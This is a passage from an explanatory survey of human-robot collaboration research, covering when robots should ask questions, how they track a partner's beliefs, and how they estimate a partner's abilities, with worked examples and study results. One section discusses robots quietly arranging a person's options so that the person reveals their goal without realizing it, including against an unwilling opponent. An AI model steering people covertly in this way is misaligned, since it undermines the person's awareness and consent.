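Asking is also less useful when the answers are unreliable. Suppose the robot hears the right answer only 90% of the time. After it has seen its partner take one step, a question would cut its chance of error from 12% to 10%. That saves about 0.08, which is less than the question's cost of 0.3. At the start, when the robot has no other evidence, asking still saves much more than it costs.

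### Planning words and actions together

In a longer task, the robot also has to decide whether to ask now or later, and what it could do with the answer several steps on. A POMDP planner can handle this by treating a question as one more action, with the partner's reply as the observation. The value of asking is

$$Q(b, \text{ask}) = -c + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b)\,V(b_o)$$

where $b$ is the robot's current posterior, $c$ is the cost of the question, $b_o$ is the posterior after reply $o$, and $V$ is the best expected reward from there on. The planner calculates the same kind of value for moving and for waiting, and chooses the highest. It doesn't need a separate rule for how uncertain the robot must be before it speaks.

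*Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2020) presents a planner called CommPlan. In the test, a person and a robot arm prepared four meals in a small kitchen. The person made sandwiches and the robot poured juice, and they could not use the same spot at the same time. The robot could see where the person was but not where they meant to go next. It could announce its own next move, ask where the person was going, or tell them where to make the next sandwich. The planner chose among 13 actions, including these messages, in a model with about 31 million states, and had 0.3 seconds for each decision.

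The developer sets the penalty for speaking. In the experiment, the penalty for a message fell exponentially from 15 if the robot had only just spoken to 1 after three seconds of silence, so it was about 3.9 after 1.5 seconds. Unhelkar and colleagues also chose the probability that the person would reply (90%) and that the robot would receive a true answer (90%). They learned how people move around the kitchen from recordings of three people working without any talk, then added the effects of the robot's messages by hand.

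Fifteen people each worked with three versions of the robot. One never spoke, and another followed handwritten rules, such as asking whenever no destination had a probability of at least 35%. The team lost reward for every moment the task took and for collisions, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Robot | Team reward | Time (seconds) | Messages from robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −292.2 | 95.4 | 0 |
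| Handwritten rules | −312.2 | 98.7 | 4.4 |
| CommPlan | −236.4 | 88.4 | 5.4 |

CommPlan earned significantly more reward than either alternative. The differences in time were not statistically significant, and participants did not rate the three robots differently. The handwritten rules produced fewer messages than CommPlan in this experiment, so their weakness was probably which messages the robot sent and when. This differs from the complaint in MIT CSAIL's *Teaching robots workplace etiquette*, which quotes Li comparing handwritten policies to "a co-worker who keeps bugging you on Slack".

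In one recorded run, a robot using CommPlan began by telling the person where to make the next sandwich, because it predicted that they would otherwise get in each other's way. If the person complies, such a command removes both the uncertainty and the conflict, whereas a question removes only the uncertainty. The command also takes a choice away from the person, which the planner penalizes only if the developer has included a penalty for it.

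### What an interruption costs

The 0.3 at the table is invented, and the costs in CommPlan are a developer's judgement. Mannem, Macke and colleagues tried to measure the real cost in *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023). Each of 30 participants, aged 18 to 22, memorized ten words, walked to one of four stations and wrote them down. Each station needed a pen of a different colour, and the robot had to bring the right one. On the way, it asked where the person was going. A hidden operator controlled the robot, but the participants thought it was reacting to them on its own.

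The questions hardly affected memory. Participants recalled 75.3% of the words in a round with no question, and an average of 74.9% to 75.8% in rounds with one, depending on the question's timing, distance and wording. Only one comparison showed a significant loss. When the robot asked from five metres away, the share of the words participants wrote down that were correct fell from 97.9% to 95.7%.

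Participants' opinion of the robot suffered more. They rated it significantly less helpful whenever it asked a question, though often by less than one point on a five-point scale. They found the open question "What station are you going to?" significantly more distracting than silence, but did not find yes-or-no questions significantly more distracting. A robot therefore faces a trade-off, because the open question gets the whole answer at once, while a yes-or-no question may rule out only one station.

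These ratings may exaggerate how much people dislike useful questions. The robot always brought the right pen, whatever the person answered, so the questions never got participants better help. Participants also did the round with no questions first, when they were freshest. But Mannem and colleagues point out that the memory task may have been too hard or too easy to reveal a real loss of performance.

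*Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (2018) also found that people kept up their performance on a task when a robot interrupted them. Predicting when people were free to talk improved the robot's own performance. A planner that counts only the partner's lost work would underestimate the downside of asking questions, since a partner who finds the robot annoying may stop cooperating with it.

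### Asking with a guaranteed error rate

All of this assumes that the robot's probabilities are right. But a language model may give a probability of 88% to answers that are correct much less often than that. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that addresses this by checking a model's scores against cases with known answers. Ren, Dixit and colleagues used it in KnowNo, a system described in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). A language model proposes several next actions and gives each a probability. The robot keeps every action above a cut-off. It goes ahead if only one is left and asks the person to choose if there are more.

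Developers set the cut-off in a calibration step. Suppose they collect 99 table-laying scenes, label the correct next action in each, and record the probability the language model gave it. They want the robot to keep the correct action in at least 90% of new scenes. They rank the 99 probabilities from highest to lowest and use the 90th, which might be 20%, as the cut-off. If a new scene comes from the same source as these 99, the probability the model gives its correct action is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of reaching the cut-off.

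Suppose the model gives 70% to plates, 25% to glasses and 5% to napkins. Plates and glasses both pass, so the robot asks. If the figures were 90%, 8% and 2%, only plates would pass, and the robot would fetch them.

The guarantee holds even if the language model is badly calibrated. A poor model tends to produce a low cut-off, so the robot asks more often. If the person always answers correctly, the robot will choose a wrong action in at most 10% of scenes. (For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on whole sequences, because a 10% risk at every step would soon add up.)

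The 10% is an average over all scenes, including those in which the robot asks. If the robot acts alone in 40% of scenes and makes all its mistakes in those scenes, it could be wrong in a quarter of them. The guarantee also requires new scenes to resemble the calibration scenes, so it may not hold in a household with different habits.

Conformal prediction also treats all mistakes alike, so fetching the wrong napkins counts as much as spilling the soup. Under the value-of-information test, the robot must be much more certain before touching the pot than before fetching napkins. The developers can choose a lower error rate for dangerous jobs, but the robot will then ask more questions.

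### Asking only what could change the plan

*Knowing When to Ask* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a search-and-rescue drone with two planning modes, one in which it can ask questions and one in which it only watches. In the first, an operator might tell the drone aloud to take medicine to an injured person. A language model estimates which object in view the operator means. If several are plausible, the system gathers more information, for example by comparing their sizes or asking the operator.

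The drone then plans a route around obstacles that it may or may not be able to pass, such as smoke or a net. The search looks for the best route under different assumptions about which obstacles are passable. If an obstacle makes no difference to the choice of route, the drone never asks about it. For the rest, it works out the cheapest series of questions:

$$V(s) = \min_U \big[\lambda_1 + |U|\,\lambda_2 + \mathbb{E}\,V(s')\big]$$

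Here $s$ records what the drone knows about each obstacle, $U$ is the group of obstacles to ask about next, and $s'$ is what the drone will know after the answer. Each round of questions adds $\lambda_1$ to the cost $V$, plus $\lambda_2$ for every obstacle it covers. $V$ is zero once only one route fits the answers.

Fang and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 10 and $\lambda_2$ to 1. Asking about two obstacles together therefore has a cost of 12. Asking about them separately has a cost of 11 for the first and another 11 if the second turns out to matter, so its expected cost is lower only if the chance of needing the second answer is below one in eleven.

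This calculation leaves out how bad a mistake would be, because the drone keeps asking until it has settled on one route. By the same rule, the robot at the table would still ask after its partner's second step, even though it would be wrong less than 2% of the time if it didn't ask.

Fang and colleagues compared a drone using the method with one that never asked questions and one that asked about every uncertainty. In 25 simulated scenarios, both drones that asked questions always succeeded, while the one that never asked succeeded in 71% of the simple scenarios and 40% of the complex ones. In tests with a physical drone and three commands, the new method averaged 1.3 questions, 51.9% fewer than the 2.7 for the ask-everything method, and both succeeded every time. The researchers planned each command five times but flew it only once, so the perfect success rate is based on three flights.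 They counted the questions but did not measure how much the questions bothered the operator.

In the second mode, the drone infers which task the person is heading for from their distance and direction of movement. When its top guess has a probability of at least 50%, it joins the person if the task needs both of them and looks for a different task if it doesn't. In physical tests with a person driving a ground vehicle, the drone's top guess was right 95% of the time, and the pair finished in 20.6 seconds on average, compared with 27.6 seconds when the drone went to the nearest unfinished task. The comparison is weak because the drone ignored the person in the slower runs.

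The task type determines which mode the system uses, so the drone can't start by watching and then ask a question when it becomes unsure. Fang and colleagues leave switching modes during a task to future work, but the robot at the table has to decide at every step whether to switch.

### Acting to find out

A robot can also act so that its partner's next action is informative. For example, a partner who fetches a tray doesn't reveal which item they want, but if the robot brings the tray, the partner's next step will probably be towards that item. Someone had to fetch the tray anyway, so getting this information takes no extra work.

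Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, turned this idea into a planning method. They call a state a *critical decision point* if people with different goals would act differently there. They measure this by adding up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

$$M(s) = \sum_{i<j} D(\pi_i, \pi_j)$$

Here $\pi_i$ gives the probability of each action the partner might take next if they have goal $i$, and $D$ is a distance between two sets of probabilities, such as half the sum of the absolute differences. When the partner is about to fetch the tray, both goals lead to the same action and $M$ is 0. Once they have it, a partner who wants glasses steps left with probability 0.88 and one who wants plates does so with probability 0.12, so $M$ is 0.76.

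The robot simulates several turns ahead, alternating its own possible actions with the person's likely responses. It scores each simulated sequence on how informative the person's next action would be and how well the robot's actions suit the possible goals. It then takes the first action in the highest-scoring sequence, observes what the person does and plans again.

In the kitchen, the robot favours jobs that many recipes share, as the recipe-switching robot did. In one example, the ingredients so far would suit either a salad or a stew. The robot finishes gathering the shared ingredients but doesn't put them into anything. It learns which dish the person is making when they add kale to either the bowl or the pan.

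Ghose and colleagues tested the method on 30 recipes with a simulated cook. A meal took 18.7 steps on average if nobody made a mistake, and their robot added 0.7 steps to that. A robot that chose actions to change its beliefs as much as possible added 7.0, because it often committed to a specific recipe too early. A third robot updated its beliefs but did not steer the cook, and it added 11.0. In two demonstrations with a physical robot, one of the researchers played the cook. The new method added one step in the first and three in the second, while the alternatives added between seven and ten.

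There was no user study, so the results don't show how ordinary people respond to this kind of steering. The simulated cook never made mistakes or changed their mind. Neither side could wait or repeat an action, so a cook who had run out of shared jobs had to do something revealing. A real cook could wait to see what the robot does.

Asking would often be simpler, but Ghose and colleagues argue that it can burden the person. Someone who says "I want oatmeal for breakfast" hasn't said whether to use milk or water, which toppings to prepare, or what order to do things in. Answering questions about all of these would be tiresome, and some people can't easily answer aloud.

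One objection to probing is that it manipulates the partner. A person who is asked a question knows what the robot wants to find out and can refuse to answer, but may not realize they are giving anything away when the robot quietly arranges their options. Ghose and colleagues' method doesn't depend on the person wanting the robot to know their plan. They also used it in a game of hide-and-seek, where a robot drove its opponent towards places where the opponent's next move would reveal their plan.

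Ghose and colleagues don't address this objection, but in the kitchen it has a reasonable reply. The partner wants the robot to help, the robot's actions are mostly useful anyway, and the partner can still cook whatever they like. The reply is weaker when the robot holds back from a job it could have done just to see what the partner will do, because the partner then does extra work without knowing why. The robot could explain, but that would interrupt the partner.

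## How does a robot keep track of what its partner believes?

Suppose the partner is in the garden when someone moves the plates from the kitchen cupboard to the dining room sideboard. The robot sees this, but the partner comes back still believing that the plates are in the cupboard. Psychologists use a similar story, the Sally and Anne task, to test whether young children understand that other people can have false beliefs. Children who don't understand this expect the person to look where the object really is. A robot with a single record of the world makes the same mistake, because it has nowhere to store a belief that differs from its own.

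A robot usually keeps two records, one of its own information and one of what it estimates its partner believes. For example, the robot may have information that the plates are on the sideboard and estimate that its partner believes they are in the cupboard. From the two records, it can predict that the partner will open the cupboard and find no plates.

### Updating the partner's record

The second record has to change whenever the partner's belief changes, and only then. Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022), in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks*, describe four ways in which a person can learn that a fact has changed:

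1. They change it themselves.
2. They are present when the robot changes it.
3. They enter a place and see the result.
4. The robot tells them.

The third way works only for facts that people can see. In one example, a robot adds sugar to a man's coffee and pushes the cup towards him while he isn't paying attention. When he looks up, he can see that the cup has moved but not that the coffee has sugar in it. Favier and colleagues therefore label each fact as either observable, which people can learn by being in the right place, or inferable, which they can learn only by witnessing the action that changed it or by hearing about it.

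Let $v_t(x)$ be the true value of fact $x$ at step $t$, and $B^H_t(x)$ the value in the partner's record. The update is

$$B^H_{t+1}(x) = \begin{cases} v_{t+1}(x) & \text{if the partner sees } x \text{, hears about it, or does or watches the action that changes it} \\ B^H_t(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

While the partner is in the garden, none of the conditions in the first line holds, so the robot's record of the partner's beliefs still has the plates in the cupboard. The robot updates that record when the partner walks into the dining room, where the plates are in plain view.

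The rule makes strong assumptions: anyone in a room notices everything visible in it and everything that happens there, the robot always knows the truth, and the partner is always certain, even when wrong. The method also can't track what the partner learns from an object's absence. A real person who opened the cupboard and found it empty would stop believing the plates were there, but the record of the partner's beliefs doesn't change because "no plates in the cupboard" isn't one of its facts. Favier and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and their planner gets around it by having the robot tell the person where the object is.

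### When a false belief is worth correcting

The robot could tell its partner about every change they missed, but most of what it said would be useless to them. The test for telling is like the test for asking. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that the partner wants plates, an independent 0.5 chance that they missed the move, and a penalty of 4 for a wasted trip to the cupboard. Telling them where the plates are saves

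$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 4 = 1$$

on average. If speaking has a penalty of 0.3, as before, the robot gains 0.7 by speaking up.

If the robot were 90% sure that the partner had seen the move, telling them would save only 0.2, so it should keep quiet. In general, it should speak when the chance that the partner both wants plates and missed the move is above 0.075. This chance can rise as the robot watches the partner. If the partner sets off towards the cupboard, it rises from 25% to 32%, using the likelihoods from the cupboard example in the first section, and telling them would save about 1.3.

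*An Implemented Theory of Mind to Improve Human-Robot Shared Plans Execution* (Devin and Alami, 2016) describes a robot that estimates, during a task, what a person knows about the world, the goal and the shared plan. ("Theory of mind" is the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to others.) The robot speaks when a gap in that knowledge could endanger the plan. *Using human knowledge awareness to adapt collaborative plan generation, explanation and monitoring* describes a related robot, which models what a person knows about each task in the plan and adapts its explanations accordingly.

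A robot that checks for false beliefs only during the task can't prepare for them. Favier and colleagues moved the check into planning. Their planner simulates each course of action the person might take and, at every step, updates its records of the true state and of what the person believes. It then looks for differences between the two that would change which actions the person considers next or the effects of those actions.

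When the planner finds such a difference, it searches for the fewest facts the robot could mention to fix it. It tries correcting single facts first, then pairs, and so on, until the remaining errors no longer affect what the person could do next.

In one test problem, a person and a robot cook pasta. The robot turns on the stove and salts the water. The person fetches the pasta from the next room and can pour it in only after the robot has done both. If the person leaves before the robot starts, they can see when they return that the stove is on, but not that the water is salted. They might wait indefinitely for the robot to add salt, so the planner has the robot tell them about the salt but not about the stove.

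This rule is cruder than the calculation at the table because it ignores how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. The robot would mention the plates even to a partner who almost certainly wanted glasses, as long as they might fetch plates next. Favier and colleagues similarly call their reasoning "myopic" because it corrects any error that changes the person's options, without checking whether the error would hurt the task.

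They tested the planner on the pasta task and a box-packing task, with 512 starting situations for each. The simulated person began with at least one false belief in 87.5% of these. An older version of the planner, which assumed that everyone knows about every action, found a workable plan 21.8% of the time on average. The new version always found one, and 61.9% of its plans had the robot say something. In many of the others, the person corrected their own beliefs by looking around.

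These tests used only simulated people, whose beliefs followed the planner's own rules, and a plan counted as workable if it suited the simulated person. The perfect score therefore shows that the method is consistent, but not that real people's beliefs change in this way.

### Waiting until the partner can see

The robot can sometimes prevent a false belief without speaking. In the pasta task, it could wait for the person to come back and then add the salt in front of them. Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2023) added this option to their planner in *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning*. When an action the person doesn't see would give them a harmful false belief, the planner tries postponing it until they are there to watch, and keeps the delay only if it doesn't make them wait.

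In this version of the pasta task, the robot also has to wipe the counter, which it can do while the person is away. The person won't know that the counter is clean, but their work doesn't depend on it, so the robot says nothing. The salt is different because the person can add it too, and may salt the water a second time if they don't know the robot already has.

Across 1,536 simulated problems in three tasks, delaying actions reduced the share of plans that included communication from 72.6% to 68.1%. The effect is modest, partly because a delay can't help when the person starts with a false belief. Delaying would be more useful in a noisy workshop, where speech is hard to follow.

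A real partner may also know that they don't know something. Someone who comes back to a pot of water may wonder whether it has salt in it and ask. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) ext ‌ends the planner so that the robot can choose to tell the person something, answer their question or delay an action until the person is there to see it. In a companion paper by the same researchers, *Human-Aware Epistemic Task Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), the robot acts in front of the person to narrow down what they consider possible. Both papers report only preliminary experiments. *Reasoning on Human Beliefs and Decisions and Integrating their Anticipation* combines belief tracking with a model in which the person and the robot act at the same time, whereas the earlier planners made them take turns.

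### A test with people

*Decisional issues during Human-Robot Joint Action* (Devin, 2017) reports a later test, on a physical robot, of the system that Devin and Alami began. In the study, 21 people worked with the robot to scan coloured cubes and put them in boxes. Some people in a pilot had hurried back to the robot so that they wouldn't miss anything it did, so in the study itself the experimenter called each person away partway through to build a Lego model.

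Each person worked with four versions of the robot. Two used an older system, which either announced everything or said nothing. The other two used a new system that told people about scans they had missed. The new system also left some choices, such as who would store a red cube, open until they came up. One version then asked the person, and the other adapted to what the person did.

Participants rated the new system significantly higher overall, and higher on every part of the questionnaire except the one about the robot's speech. That part is the most relevant to belief tracking because it covered whether the robot gave the right information at the right time. The version that asked questions scored significantly higher on speech than the silent robot and the adapting one, but not than the robot that announced everything. Some participants told Devin that they felt stressed and found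 the constant talk comforting, though they expected it to become annoying over time.

People clearly preferred the new system, but the study can't show that this was because it kept track of their beliefs. The new system also made decisions differently, and its choice of actions was among its largest advantages. A cleaner test would keep the decision-making the same and vary only whether the robot remembered what the person had missed.

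### Beliefs about beliefs

The partner has beliefs about the robot's beliefs as well. If they think the robot was in the kitchen the whole time and would have seen anyone move the plates, they may expect it to mention a move, and take its silence to mean that the plates are still in the cupboard. If they think the robot was in another room, its silence tells them nothing. To predict how the partner will react, the robot needs to estimate what they believe that it believes. (The partner's beliefs about what the robot can do and wants raise further problems, which a later section covers.)

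*Epistemic planning* deals with problems like this. Actions in ordinary planning change facts about the world, but here they can also change what each party knows or believes. A goal can be something like "the partner knows where the plates are".

Epistemic planners usually represent beliefs with a set of possible worlds. For example, the plates might be in the cupboard in one world and on the sideboard in another. Each party ranks the worlds by plausibility and believes whatever is true in all the worlds they rank highest. To check whether the robot believes that its partner believes a statement, the planner starts with the worlds the robot finds most plausible. For each one, it looks up the worlds the partner would find most plausible and confirms that the statement is true in all of them.

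A version called *conditional doxastic logic* ("doxastic" means "about belief") also specifies in advance how people will change their minds. The formula $B_a^{\psi}\varphi$ means "$a$ believes $\varphi$, given $\psi$". For example, a partner may believe that the plates are in the cupboard, but would believe that they are on the sideboard if the robot said so.

*Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (Zhang and Williams, 2023) applies this logic to beliefs about plans. In the paper, each possible world is a list of rules that a plan must satisfy, so two teammates can agree about their current situation and still disagree about which plans will work.

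In their example, a robot fetches a mug or a glass, and a person gets coffee or orange juice. Coffee has to go in the mug and juice in the glass. The robot knows this rule, but the person thinks any drink can go in any container, and the robot knows that the person thinks this. The model needs two worlds, one with the rule, which the robot believes is the real one, and one without it, which the person believes is the real one.

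The robot can deal with the disagreement by announcing "coffee" or by explaining the rule:

| | Plans allowed in the robot's world | Plans allowed in the person's world |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Mug with coffee, glass with juice | All four combinations |
| After the robot announces "coffee" | Mug with coffee | Mug with coffee, glass with coffee |
| After the robot explains the rule instead | Mug with coffee, glass with juice | None, because this world is ruled out |

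The robot can announce "coffee" only if it believes that a plan with coffee is possible. The announcement then adds "the drink is coffee" to the list of rules in both worlds. The person is still wrong about the containers, but this no longer matters because the robot fetches the container and will choose the mug.

When the robot explains that it believes the rule, the system removes every world in which the robot doesn't believe it. This includes the person's original world, where neither the robot nor the person believes the rule. Only the robot's world is left, so the person now believes the rule too.

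That assumes the person trusts the robot. To represent someone who doesn't, the model must include a third world, in which the robot believes the rule but is mistaken. That world is consistent with what the robot said, so the explanation doesn't eliminate it. If the person finds it more plausible than the robot's world, they will accept that the robot is sincere and still think any container will do.

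### What nesting adds to the computation

The number of possible states of belief grows extremely fast with each level of nesting. For a single yes-or-no fact, such as whether the plates are in the cupboard, the partner can be in three states: believing that they are, believing that they aren't, or being unsure. The robot can have beliefs about both the fact and the partner's belief. These combine in 2 × 3 = 6 ways, and the robot may consider any non-empty set of the combinations possible, so it can be in $2^6 - 1 = 63$ states of belief. At the next level, the partner can have beliefs about the fact and the robot's 63 states, which gives 126 combinations and $2^{126} - 1$ states of belief, or about $8.5 \times 10^{37}$.

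No planner lists all of these, but a planner does have to distinguish the ones that might come up. Most of the growth comes from uncertainty. If both parties were always certain, as Favier and colleagues assume, each further level would add only one more record of the world.

Prediction also adds computation. Zhang and Williams's program, EPike, simulates what both parties might do over the next three physical actions. It evaluates each action the person might take once under the person's beliefs, to estimate whether they would choose it, and once under the robot's beliefs, to estimate whether it would work. At the next simulated step, it does the same for the response. This doubles the number of branches at every step, on top of the usual growth from having several actions to choose from.

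To decide whether speaking is worthwhile, EPike also multiplies a plan's score by 0.9 for each explanation or question and by 0.85 for each announcement of intent. It gives a score of zero to any action that would contradict what the other party believes, so the robot explains itself before doing something unexpected.

Zhang and Williams compared pairs of simulated agents running EPike with pairs in which each agent assumed its teammate shared all its beliefs. The tasks included making breakfast, solving word puzzles and search and rescue. Given enough computing time, the EPike pairs succeeded more often, and they made fewer mistakes that ruined the task. When they didn't succeed, usually both agents had stopped acting. In some cases the program ran out of time to find a good move, and in others each agent wrongly expected the other to go first.

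The program took much longer when the agents disagreed about more rules and when the task was larger. When they agreed about everything, it was nearly as fast as the simpler program. Zhang and Williams did not measure the effect of nesting depth.

Their method can't handle the moved plates, because it assumes that both parties see every action. The planner from Favier and colleagues can, but it can't represent what the partner believes about the robot's beliefs. Richer epistemic planners can handle both. Favier and colleagues object that these planners need someone to specify who learns what from each action. Even for walking into a room, this means listing everything a person might notice there. Their own planner works this out from where the person is.

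### Does the record match what people believe?

All these methods use rules to update the robot's record of what its partner believes, so it's important to know how well the rules fit real people. One way to check is to measure a person's *situation awareness*, their understanding of what is going on around them. It has three levels: knowing the current facts, understanding what they mean for the task, and predicting what will happen next. A standard way to measure it is to stop the task without warning and ask the person questions about the task.

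In *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, Kolb and Feigh (2024) used this method with a version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which a person and a robot cook and serve soup. They recruited 42 people online and kept the data from 30, leaving out those who seemed to ignore the task. Participants could see only the part of the kitchen in front of them. Each played four rounds of up to 90 seconds in different kitchens. Every 30 seconds, the game paused for two multiple-choice questions, such as where the closest tomato was or how many more soups the team could make. The dataset contains these answers and a full recording of each game.

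Kolb and Feigh then replayed the recordings and tried to predict the answers. They gave the robot a record of the objects it had seen, and filtered this through the participant's field of view to get a second record of what the participant should know. To answer the questions from the second record, they used either a set of handwritten logical rules or GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, which received the record and a description of the game.

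Both methods agreed with participants' answers about 50% to 75% of the time, with half credit for near misses. GPT-4 scored somewhat higher than the rules when the robot could see the whole kitchen, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). With a limited view, the two scored almost the same. GPT-4's practical advantage is that it can answer questions nobody has written rules for. But both methods used the same belief record, so the comparison tests how well GPT-4 reasons about a record, not how well it can build one.

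Kolb and Feigh expected the predictions to get much worse when the robot could see less of the kitchen. They tried 14 fields of view and found no significant drop, though a study with 30 people could miss a small one. A limited view did cause some errors, as when a participant put a plate on a counter while out of the robot's sight. The robot's record still had the participant holding the plate, and so did its record of the participant's beliefs, even though the participant knew they had put it down. An error in the robot's own record can therefore lead it to attribute a false belief to its partner.

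The more serious problem appeared even when the robot could see everything. Its record of participants' beliefs matched their answers about as well as the true state of the kitchen did. In this game, a robot that assumed its partner knew everything would have done nearly as well as one that tracked what its partner had seen. Kolb and Feigh attribute this to participants soon seeing most of the changes that mattered for the questions, but not always remembering them. Tracking what people could see might help more in a task where partners spend longer apart, as in the example of the partner in the garden.

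A better record would include the chance that the partner didn't notice something or has forgotten it. Suppose the partner was in the dining room when the plates arrived but was looking at their phone, and there is a 0.3 chance that they missed them. If there is still a 0.5 chance that they want plates, telling them saves 0.5 × 0.3 × 4 = 0.6 on average, twice the penalty for speaking. A robot that assumes people notice everything in the room would not tell them.

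## How does a robot learn what its partner can and cannot do?

When a partner leaves a pot of soup on the stove, the robot should carry it to the table if the partner can't lift it, but leave it there if the partner is keeping the soup hot. The robot can't tell which is true just from seeing that nobody has moved the pot.

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.3 that the partner can't lift the pot. Someone who can't lift it always leaves it, and someone who can still leaves it 40% of the time. After the partner has left it once,

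$$P(\text{cannot} \mid \text{left}) = \frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.4} \approx 0.52$$

If the partner leaves it three times, the probability rises to 0.87. If they lift it even once, it drops to zero.

The figure of 0.87 assumes that an able partner decides afresh each time. If 40% of able people always leave the pot because they like their soup very hot, the second and third omissions add no information, and the probability stays at 0.52 however long the robot watches. To tell a lasting preference from an inability, the robot needs an occasion when the preference doesn't apply, such as when the guests are seated and waiting for soup. If even those who like it very hot would leave the pot only 5% of the time then, one more omission raises the probability from 0.52 to 0.96.

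A robot's mistakes about what its partner can do also lead to mistakes about what the partner wants, as Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Getting to Know One Another*. A partner who can't reach the glasses on the top shelf may start with the plates instead. A robot that assumes the partner can reach everything will conclude that they prefer plates.

Teammates can also hide a partner's limit. If the robot always moves the pot before anyone needs it, the partner never has to try. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with simulated robots that carry an object together, where one robot can make up for the other's stiff joint. The able robot's extra work is a clue to the other's limit. With two fixed robot arms, estimating the limits from both robots' movements roughly halved the error compared with using only the limited robot's movements.

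### Learning from completed work

The problem is easier when the robot knows what the person was trying to do. *Capability Models and Their Applications in Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2015) presents a method for this case, building on an earlier version in *Learning of Agent Capability Models with Applications in Multi-agent Planning* (Zhang and Kambhampati, 2014). The 2015 paper defines a capability as the probability that a person has some way of getting from one partly described situation to another, such as from having coffee beans to having coffee. The robot doesn't need to know how the person makes the coffee.

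This suits a manager who sees only results. In their example, couriers deliver packages, and some are too weak to carry a heavy one without a trolley. The manager knows which packages arrived but not what happened on the way. For each situation, the model keeps a count $a$ of successes and a count $b$ of failures, both starting at 1, and estimates the probability of success as

$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

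Suppose a courier delivers seven of eight packages with a trolley and two of six without one. Adding one success and one failure to each count gives estimated success rates of 8/10 with a trolley and 3/8 without, so the manager should have a robot bring the courier a trolley. These counts measure ability only if the courier was trying to deliver every package. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the method on toy block-stacking problems, with no human participants.

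Lee and colleagues keep similar counts for individual actions. They model the effects of a successful action separately from a particular person's chance of succeeding at it, so a robot can apply what it has learned about that person to a new task. In a study with 28 people, each person worked with a robot to collect the items on a shopping list that only the person knew, and neither could pick up every item. The teams did better with this method, and there was some evidence that people trusted the robot more. But the robot learns about people's abilities from their attempts, and people seldom attempt things they know they can't do, such as lifting a pot.

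Factory schedulers mostly avoid this difficulty because they assign the work. They also need to know how fast each person is, which changes with practice. Liu, Natarajan and Gombolay (2020), in *Human-Robot Team Coordination with Dynamic and Latent Human Task Proficiencies*, timed 20 people assembling Lego kits and found that average times fell along an exponential curve. *Learning Coordination Policies over Heterogeneous Graphs for Human-Robot Teams* (2023), which describes a later scheduler, uses the same curve:

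$$y = c + k e^{-ri}$$

Here $y$ is the time the task takes, $i$ is the number of times the person has done it before, $c$ is the time they eventually settle at, $k$ is how much longer they take at first, and $r$ is how fast they learn. With $c = 60$ seconds, $k = 40$ and $r = 0.5$, the first attempt takes 100 seconds and the third about 75.

Liu and colleagues' scheduler updates each worker's curve after every task. It also gives people jobs they haven't tried, even when this may be slower, because otherwise it couldn't learn who is good at them. In an experiment with 90 people, schedules that favoured this exploration made teams significantly more efficient and more fluent. A household robot can't assign jobs to its partner this way, so it has to learn from whatever the partner chooses to do.

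### CE-CM

*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska et al., 2026) describes CE-CM (Capability Estimation via Contextual Models), a method for partners the robot can't control. Ad-hoc teamwork means working with an unfamiliar partner without agreeing on a plan beforehand. CE-CM represents the partner as a list of ones and zeros, such as 1 for "can pick up plates" and 0 for "can't put things down in the bedroom". The list describes the person and not the task, so what the robot learns while they tidy the study can help it when they later tidy the kitchen.

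Tisnikar and colleagues let the modeled partner attempt an action that needs a capability the partner lacks, but the attempt leaves the world unchanged. They chose this over deleting the action because what a person can do depends on the situation. For example, someone may be able to lift an empty pot but not a full one.

After each task, the robot goes through these steps:

1. It samples 500 possible capability lists.
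2. For each list, it plans the finished task again for both parties, as if that list were correct. This gives a predicted sequence of states.
3. It compares each prediction with what the pair actually did, and keeps the list if the two are similar enough.
4. For each capability, it works out what share of the kept lists include it. If the share is above one half, the robot treats the partner as having that capability.
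5. It plans the next task for both parties using these estimates, but carries out only its own part.

If 40 lists pass the comparison and 10 of them include "can lift the pot", the share is 0.25, and the robot plans to lift the pot itself.

CE-CM can learn from omissions because it assumes that the robot knows how the pair would divide the work if the partner had no limits. In the household test, handling a plate had a cost of 1 for the person and 4 for the robot, so an able person should handle the plates. If the robot ends up handling them, the person probably can't. In the pot example, this amounts to lowering the chance that an able partner leaves the pot from 40% to nearly zero. Blankets had the same cost for both, so the robot learns much less when the person leaves one to it.

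Step 4 pools the lists from all the tasks so far, which isn't a Bayesian update and can weaken good evidence. In the household test, each sampled list had an 80% chance of including any given capability. Suppose only one of three tasks involves the pot, and that task clearly shows that the partner can't lift it. If each task adds the same number of lists to the pool, the share that includes lifting is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0)/3, or 0.53. The robot would leave the pot to the partner, although Bayes' rule would put the probability that they can lift it close to zero.

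This apparently did little harm in the household simulation, where a robot and a simulated person tidied an apartment. The list had 20 capabilities. One simulated person could handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom, and another could do everything except put things down in the bedroom and living room. After five tasks, CE-CM got almost none of the capabilities wrong for either person.

Coordination also improved. The simulated person could override the robot when its next action conflicted with their plan. Overrides fell from about 75% of actions to below 5% for the more limited person and below 30% for the more capable one. Some of the remaining overrides were about the order of jobs rather than who should do them.

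### When there are many good plans

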